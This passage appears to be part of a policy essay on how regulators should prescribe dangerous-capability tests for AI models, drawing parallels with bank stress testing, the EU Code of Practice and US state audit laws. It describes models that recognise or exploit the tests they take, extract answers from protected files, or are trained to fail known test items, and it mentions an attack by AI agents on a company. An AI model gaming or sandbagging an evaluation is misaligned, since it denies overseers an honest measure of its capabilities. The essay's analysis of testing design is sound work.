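Unlike a bank's loan portfolio, an AI model can recognise or exploit the test it is taking. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. The statistical range for the middle one ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. No way of scoring cheating is obviously right. A model that extracts the answer from a protected file has not done the programming task, but it has shown a skill that is relevant to an assessment of hacking.

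METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Having more than one source of evidence was useful because one test had stopped producing a usable result. But OpenAI had supplied the other scores, so they were not an independent check on its model.

These examples support different policies. A common harness makes models easier to compare, and without one people draw false comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. But if the games had measured something dangerous and the threshold had been 80 percent, a regulator who prescribed the standard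 harness would have passed Astra, even though anyone who used it with OpenAI's ordinary settings would have had the dangerous version.

### A biology trial and two precautionary decisions

The best-known disagreement about an actual danger concerns biology. Language models outperform experts on several written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, but they may still be unable to teach a beginner to do laboratory work, because much of the difficulty is in carrying out the steps.

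*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this directly with the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had no more than about ten participants. In the new trial, novices attempted practical laboratory tasks with or without language models. Few people in either group completed the whole sequence of tasks, and those with language models did not do significantly better.

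Developers judged models from the same period more cautiously. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

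The trial does not prove these decisions wrong. The developers asked whether they could rule out a danger. The trial tested for an effect, and a study can easily fail to detect an effect without ruling one out. Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed without a model and 10 percent with one. With a hundred people in each group, we would expect five successes against ten, and chance alone could quite often produce a gap that large. The trial also studied only novices, so its results reveal little about what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

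A regulator would probably have called these models dangerous if it accepted only written tests, but probably not if it accepted only trials with novices. The trial's results appeared in February 2026, long after the developers had to decide whether to release the models. Written tests are quick enough to influence that decision, but they measure something less directly related to the harm. Each method makes up for a weakness in the other, which is a better reason to use both than their disagreement.

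### Gaming when a low score is the good result

Developers usually want high scores. A good result on a programming benchmark helps sell a model, and OpenAI had good reason to find out why its models did badly at the ARC games. But in a dangerous-capability assessment, a high score can delay the product or make it more expensive to protect, so the developer can benefit from a low score, as a bank saves money when its measured risk is low. A developer's diligence with ordinary benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that it will be equally diligent in testing for dangerous capabilities.

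A developer can get a low score most simply by putting less effort into elicitation. It could allow one attempt at each task where an attacker would make ten, or use a harness that discards the model's reasoning. It would not have to say anything false, just as a bank does not when it picks the most lenient of several plausible models. A developer short of time might also elicit poorly without meaning to, and an outsider who saw only the final score could not tell whether it was deliberate.

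If the answers to the test tasks get into the training data by accident, the model looks more dangerous than it is. But a developer that knows the tasks in advance can also train the model to refuse or fail them, while it remains able to help with slightly different ones. Some American banks did something similar when they bought cheap insurance against the stress scenario. Held-out test items, which the assessors keep from the developer, make this gaming harder, but they don't address weak elicitation if the developer still runs the test.

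Mehta calls gaming the most structurally important weakness of the proposed rules, and one of their measures illustrates it. The measure counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave:

CRTH = Σ h × ι × α,

where h is each expert's hours, ι is a weight for the expert's independence and α is a weight for access to the model. Mehta's illustrative values for α are 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for access only through an ordinary interface. Suppose all the experts are fully independent. A developer can then earn 200 points with 200 hours of full access or with 1,000 hours through the interface. If the thousand hours consist of people trying the same few tricks, the developer has paid for points and learned very little. Mehta suggests discounting repeated work, but somebody then has to judge what counts as repetition.

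Mehta goes too far in calling the parallel with banks' gaming of the Basel rules "exact", because banks' estimates can eventually be checked against what happens. Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared German banks' predicted defaults with actual ones and showed that the banks had understated risk. If a developer understates the danger of a model, there may be no attack to reveal it, or an attack that can't be traced to the model. Mehta acknowledges a related difficulty, that AI capability has no balance sheet for an auditor to check. We should therefore expect gaming to be harder to detect in AI than in banking, and the lack of proven cases is not very reassuring.

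### What happens to developers' own tests?

*DFAST monoculture is its own test*, a Risk.net article about the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, recalls a comparison that Bill Dudley made in 2011 as president of the New York Fed. He likened a supervisor who tells banks in detail how to perform a test to a parent who shows a child how to solve every homework problem, and so never finds out what the child can do alone. Judge similarly favours the tests that banks run with their own tools, because they give supervisors separate information about how well a bank manages risk.

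OpenAI's audits are a good example of what in-house work can contribute in AI. OpenAI's own specialists found faults in a programming test that the whole industry was using, then found similar faults in the replacement the company had recommended. But programming is commercially valuable, so OpenAI would want to measure it accurately whatever a regulator did. A developer has much less commercial reason to know how far its model could help somebody make a biological weapon. If a prescribed test were enough to satisfy the regulator, developers would probably cut back first on in-house work on dangers of that kind.

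This worry applies mainly to developers who already do serious testing. A developer that does no testing would do more if a regulator required some. An AI regulator can't assume that every developer already has a risk department, as bank regulators could assume of large banks when they wrote their rules. There is little direct evidence either way, because voluntary tests have been common for only a few years and nobody has compared developers' own efforts before and after a binding requirement.

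A decline in in-house testing would be hard to see from the published results. Suppose a developer used to run the common test and three of its own, and now runs only the common one. Its published score is the same as before, but it has lost the chance that one of its own tests would find something the common test missed.

### When do different tests help?

Suppose five developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and each test has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If all five use the same test, it will either catch the capability in every model or miss it in every model. Suppose also that different tests make independent errors, which is the most favorable assumption for using a variety of tests.

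| Arrangement | Chance of missing at least one model | Chance of missing all five |
|---|---|---|
| One shared test | 10% | 10% |
| Five different tests, one for each developer | 41% | 0.001% |
| The same three different tests on every model | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With five different tests, the chance that every one of them works is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so at least one misses in the other 41 percent of cases. The average number of dangerous models that get through is one half in both of the first two rows. Variety between developers keeps that average the same but makes five misses at once extremely unlikely and a single miss common.

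This trade-off is worthwhile if the main danger is joint failure, as it often is in banking, but not if one miss is enough to cause harm. An attacker needs only one model and can look for the one the tests missed, so the safety of the other four gives no protection. Different tests at different developers are then worse than a single shared test. To reduce the danger, assessors have to run different tests on each model, as in the last row, where a model gets through only if all three tests miss it. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent per model.

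More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models and a single alarm stops a release, three independent tests will stop about 14 percent of harmless models. Developers could reasonably complain, and assessors would need a way to investigate an alarm before acting on it.

Errors in real tests are unlikely to be independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five AI coding agents, running on 23 models, write 48 versions of one program in three programming languages. Diversity helped, but many versions failed in the same situations, so their failures were far from independent. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. Assessors who use AI models to write,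 run and mark their tests could therefore have several nominally different tests with much the same blind spots.

Even a modest shared weakness removes most of the benefit in the example. Suppose half of each test's 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model comes from a weakness that all the tests share. Three tests together will then miss a dangerous model slightly more than 5 percent of the time, fifty times as often as in the table. A fourth test of the same kind would make almost no difference.

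Tests that work in different ways are more likely to miss different things. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers judged that 9.4 percent of the tasks had tests that checked too little, while a review of the same tasks based on AI agents put the figure at 4.1 percent. A second team of agents might well have overlooked the same flawed tasks as the first.

It is hard to tell whether two tests share a fault, because the answer depends on how much the analyst expects their errors to overlap. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) finds a similar problem in measuring agreement between AI models, where apparent monoculture can almost vanish when the analyst chooses a different baseline for expected agreement. Suppose two tests each miss 10 percent of dangerous models. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 1 percent. But suppose neither test ever misses the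 capability in half of these models, where it is easy to detect, and each independently misses it in 20 percent of the other half, where it is hard to detect. Both tests then miss 4 percent of the hard half, or 2 percent of all the dangerous models. An analyst who expected 1 percent will conclude that the tests share a fault, although the difference in difficulty fully explains the extra overlap. In either case, an assessor who relied on the two tests would let the same 2 percent through.

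## How much of a capability assessment should a regulator prescribe?

A regulator can fix some parts of an assessment and leave the rest to the developer, much as the 1996 bank rules set the confidence level for VaR but let banks choose the model. The table divides an assessment into seven parts.

| Part | What a common rule gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | No developer can skip an awkward subject | Everybody neglects a danger that is not on the list |
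| Threshold | Equal treatment and legal certainty | A badly placed line is wrong for every model |
| Minimum elicitation effort | A limit on how little a weak developer can do | Good developers stop at the minimum |
| Test items | Comparable results, and one bill for building the test | Shared faults, and models trained to fail those items |
| Scoring | Scores differ only because models differ | One mistaken rule distorts every score |
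| Who runs the test | Independence from the developer | Delay, and a few testers with similar habits |
| What is reported | Outsiders can compare and check results | Paperwork, and leaks of dangerous details |

Some of these choices depend on others. A regulator can't express the threshold as a score unless it also prescribes the test, because 50 percent on an easy test means something different from 50 percent on a hard one. It can describe the threshold in words instead, such as giving a novice substantial help with a weapon, but then each developer decides which score matches the words. Minimum effort is easier to prescribe separately, because a rule that a model must get at least ten attempts at each task makes sense for most sets of tasks.

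### What the EU's Code fixes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way to comply. Developers may choose another way, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have obeyed the Act.

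The Code is most prescriptive about which harms to cover. Every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Each signatory must also look for other risks itself, which makes it less likely that they all neglect a risk missing from the list.

The Code sets a standard of effort for elicitation but doesn't name a procedure. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and must give the model the tools it would have in ordinary use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published reports with this standard. The practices it records include flexible limits on how long a model works in cyber tests, and five attempts at some questions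 about weapons.

Developers choose the test items and the thresholds. Their tests must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Unlike the fixed parameters of the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test, this standard rises as research improves. But a developer can't be sure in advance that it has met the standard, and a regulator may find it hard to prove otherwise. For each of the four harms, the developer must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then explain why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for factors such as weak elicitation.

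Qualified outsiders must also be given adequate access and time to test the model. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A developer can go without outsiders if it searches early and finds nobody suitable, or if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. To use the second exception, it must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks. Low scores on these benchmarks can therefore excuse a developer from more thorough testing, which gives it a reason not to elicit the model's full capabilities on them.

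The reporting rules are the most useful part for a regulator who doesn't want to prescribe tests. Before release, the developer must send the EU's AI Office all relevant results, with an account of the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office should then be able to see whether a developer allowed only one attempt per task. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them. The Commission can now use these powers to check a report against the model itself.

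### American laws regulate auditors more than tests

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From January 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. Developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of risks from using their own models internally (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

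*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the audit measures a company against its own standards. Suppose a developer's framework promises one attempt at each task, although an attacker would make ten. An auditor could confirm that the developer made the one attempt and find nothing wrong. The audit would catch a developer that did less than it promised, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little.

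WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that the industry group TechNet feared even this would leave auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". A prescribed test would make the auditor's job more objective, so the complaint is partly an argument for more prescription, though TechNet may not have intended it as one.

New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after heavy lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California requires independent audits.

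California has instead tried to create a supply of competent auditors. The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. According to CIO Dive, a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

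SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. A verifier can't accept a fee that depends on its findings, but a developer can still choose the verifier whose methods it expects to be most lenient. An earlier version of the bill would have limited this. Under that version, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it, a state commission would have published its own standards for assessing models, some minimum and some more demanding. The final law requires the agency only to consider existing standards when it decides whom to designate as a verifier.

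In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month.

### When governments ran the same tests

In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4 percent in the American team's test and 89.9 percent in Singapore's. After sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, the teams traced the gap to the way their software picked out the model's answer and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2 percent.

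On a test of reading comprehension, the difference in method was deliberate. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the others gave it basic ones. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. Neither benchmark measures a dangerous capability, and the institutes chose them to study testing methods. But three expert teams that met every week still produced results that could have fallen on different sides of a threshold.

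A larger exercise followed with AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of fraud, leaks of private information and hacking. In the hacking tests, two models made ten attempts at each puzzle from two benchmarks. One model succeeded in about 68 percent of attempts on the easier benchmark and about 11 percent on the harder one. The choice of benchmark affected the results more than anything else the institutes varied. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis.

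The EU's Code lets developers choose the test, among other things. A developer that wanted a low score would do better to pick a hard benchmark than to reword its instructions. The regulator can guard against this only if it knows what a score on that benchmark means, for example by finding out how people with known skills perform on it.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did affect the two models differently. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier benchmark by about 39 percent but did not clearly affect the other model's success rate. A regulator that prescribed a high temperature for all models would have seriously underestimated one of them. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before the full test. A regulator could prescribe that search and let the result determine each model's setting.

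Faults in the test environment also lowered scores. A search for error messages found signs of such faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. One puzzle told the models to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake made four of ten attempts fail. The models could have worked around many of the faults, so the percentages don't measure how much the faults lowered scores. A regulator needs transcripts as well as scores to detect problems like these.

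Scoring was unreliable too. In the tests of fraud and leaks, two other AI models judged whether an agent had behaved safely. Their verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the language and the judge. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The human reviewers counted this as unsafe, but the AI judges sometimes counted it as safe. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers. Replacing every human reviewer with the same AI judge would therefore make scores more uniform but, in most languages, would also make the agents look safer than they were.

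The network, which now has ten members, completed its first joint guidance in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance's advice on comparability, elicitation and record-keeping. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) states that the guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out agents, expert attempts to make a model misbehave, and trials of how much a model helps people. A regulator that turned the guidance into law would have a set of agreed methods for multiple-choice questions, but not for many of the tests that come closest to actual misuse.

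### The case for one method

These exercises support prescribing a method more than allowing variety. If the reading test had measured a dangerous skill and the threshold had been 80, the model would have scored above the threshold with the American method and below it with the other two. A developer free to choose could have cleared its model without cheating by using either of those two methods, each already in use by a government institute. Banks that were short of capital faced a similar choice between plausible risk models, and they tended to report lower risk.

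The variety in the mathematics scores wasn't worth keeping either. Most of the 6.5-point gap between the highest and lowest scores came from software choices that had nothing to do with the model's ability. Until the teams compared their code, their results might have looked like three independent assessments of the model. Using different methods protects against shared error only if each method can detect something the others miss, and someone has to check that it does.

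Sharing tests also saves money, which can pay for a wider variety of tests where variety is useful. Suppose a good test costs $2 million to build and $100,000 to run on one model. If ten developers each build and run their own, they spend $21 million, and each model gets one test. Building one shared test and running it on all ten models costs $3 million, so $21 million would pay for seven shared tests of every model. An attacker needs only one model that testing missed, so seven tests of each model are worth much more than one test of each, even if every developer's test is different.

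Prescription helps weak developers most, since a company with no experts in biology can run a ready-made test far more easily than it can invent one. It also holds competitors to the same minimum, which removes some of the reward for carelessness. Without it, a developer that elicits its model's capabilities well and finds a danger may have to delay its product, while a careless rival finds nothing and goes ahead.

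This is a strong case for one set of rules but a weaker one for a single test. The regulator would still have to find faults in its own tests and replace those tests before developers learned to exploit the faults. Each of the five designs below adapts an arrangement from banking to keep the advantages of a common method while limiting that danger.

### A common floor

The AI equivalent of banking's output floor is a common set of tests whose result a developer's own tests can raise but never lower. If a developer's own test gives 35 and the common one gives 55, the regulator uses 55. If they give 70 and 40, it uses 70. Both results exceed a threshold of 50. The floor is independent only if someone other than the developer runs the common tests, or at least checks how the model's capabilities were elicited.

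The regulator must pay to build these tests and keep them current. A bigger problem is that any further test a developer runs can only make its result worse, so a developer that follows its commercial interest will run only the common tests. Requiring some in-house work would help, but a developer could do it badly.

A regulator could instead reward thorough testing with a smaller safety margin. Suppose it acts at a score of 40 if a developer has done only the minimum, but at 45 if outsiders confirm that the developer has tried hard to elicit the capability. A developer whose model scores 42 on the common tests then has a reason to test further, even though it might find something worse. The reward must be small, or developers will pay for the appearance of effort, as they could under Mehta's formula for expert hours.

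### The regulator's own test beside the developer's

The Bank of England compares banks' projections with its own, and an AI regulator could compare developers' test results with its own in the same way. State testers may also find things that developers can't. UK AISI argues that state testers can use national security information in their assessments, such as information about the methods real attackers use.

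The cost includes computing as well as staff. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of model access to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the access free of charge, and METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Investigating an incident differs from routine testing before release, but an assessor could depend on the developer in either case. If a regulator relies on a developer for free access and for the models that read the evidence, its second opinion is less independent than it seems.

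The joint tests point to a more basic objection, which is that two teams will often get different results for trivial reasons, and finding those reasons takes time and skill. With a release date approaching, a developer can present every disagreement as a bug in the regulator's software, and sometimes the developer will be right. The regulator could use the higher result until the two sides have explained the difference. The developer would then want to explain it quickly, but would look harder for mistakes that raised the score than for ones that lowered it.

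### Counting the worst of several results

An AI regulator could run several tests of the same dangerous capability and act on the most alarming result, just as the Federal Reserve now counts the worse of two market shocks. A developer that trained its model to fail one test would gain nothing unless the model also failed the others.

Every extra test costs money and can raise a false alarm. The regulator can reduce false alarms by repeating a test with new tasks before it acts. In the earlier example, three independent tests each missed 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless ones. If the regulator acts only when the same test raises the alarm twice, and the errors are random each time, it stops about 0.7 percent of harmless models instead of 14 percent, but misses about 0.7 percent of dangerous models instead of 0.1 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends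 on how bad a miss would be.

Repeating a test does not help if the test is wrong. A biology test that counts ordinary textbook knowledge as dangerous will flag the same harmless models every time. Because only the worst result counts, one such test could delay the whole industry. Developers would also complain only about the strictest test, since they have no reason to mention faults in the lenient ones. If the regulator drops a test each time they complain, it will eventually be left with the tests that find the least. The regulator should therefore have to show that a test is faulty before dropping it, and should look for faults in the lenient tests with equal care.

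### Public methods and secret questions

A regulator could publish its scoring rules, elicitation standard and sample tasks, but keep the actual tasks secret and replace some of them every year. The closest banking precedent is the Federal Reserve's new system of public models and changing scenarios, although the Fed also publishes the scenarios in advance for comment. Developers would know what the regulator measures and could dispute the method, but could not train a model to fail particular questions.

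Experts must keep writing new tasks. If one expert needs two days to write a task and another needs a day to check it, replacing 200 tasks a year takes 600 working days, or nearly three experts working full time. New tasks may also be easier or harder than the old ones. The regulator can measure this by giving the new tasks to an old model. Suppose last year's model solved 50 percent of last year's tasks, and this year's model solves 60 percent of the new ones. If last year's model also solves 55 percent of the new tasks, about half of the apparent gain comes from easier tasks. Bank supervisors can't make this comparison, because they can't run this year's test on a bank as it was last year.

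Keeping tests secret from a developer takes care when the model runs on the developer's own computers. The Code forbids developers to store or analyse outside testers' inputs or the model's answers unless the testers agree. A developer that broke this rule might be hard to catch, so the most sensitive tests would be safer on computers the testers control.

The most serious objection is that mistakes last longer in questions that few people can see, as they did in FrontierMath. If the regulator published tasks after replacing them, outsiders could find such mistakes, but only after the results had been used. Even old tasks may be too dangerous to publish if they are about weapons. UK AISI describes a proposal from Canada's institute that testers fully disclose their aims and methods but withhold such sensitive data. Outside experts with security clearance could check the withheld tasks, but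 few such experts exist, and some may have helped write the tasks.

### Separating the result from the penalty

Barr proposed separating the stress test from capital requirements. An AI regulator could similarly treat a high score as a reason to investigate, without automatically blocking the model. Audits have a comparable role under SB 813, where an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system but does not settle the case.

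The Code ties the two together more closely by barring a developer from proceeding with a model if the risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria. This rule is sensible for a developer that wants to learn the truth, but it gives any other developer a reason to set lenient criteria or test less thoroughly. If a bad result led first to a conversation with the regulator, a developer would have less to lose by finding one. Investors and customers might still punish the developer, so some incentive to avoid bad results would remain.

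An AI regulator would also need an equivalent of Barr's fixed capital buffer, such as protection against theft and basic controls on misuse for every model above a certain size. This would burden harmless models with safeguards they don't need. Developers would also lose some legal certainty, because they could not predict the regulator's response from a score.

The strongest objection to this design is that the regulator could see an alarming result and do nothing. It might face the same kind of political pressure as the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from companies worth far more. A law could limit its freedom to delay by setting a deadline for the regulator to publish a decision with reasons, and by blocking the release until it does. The score would not decide the outcome, but an official who chose to disregard it would have to sign the decision.
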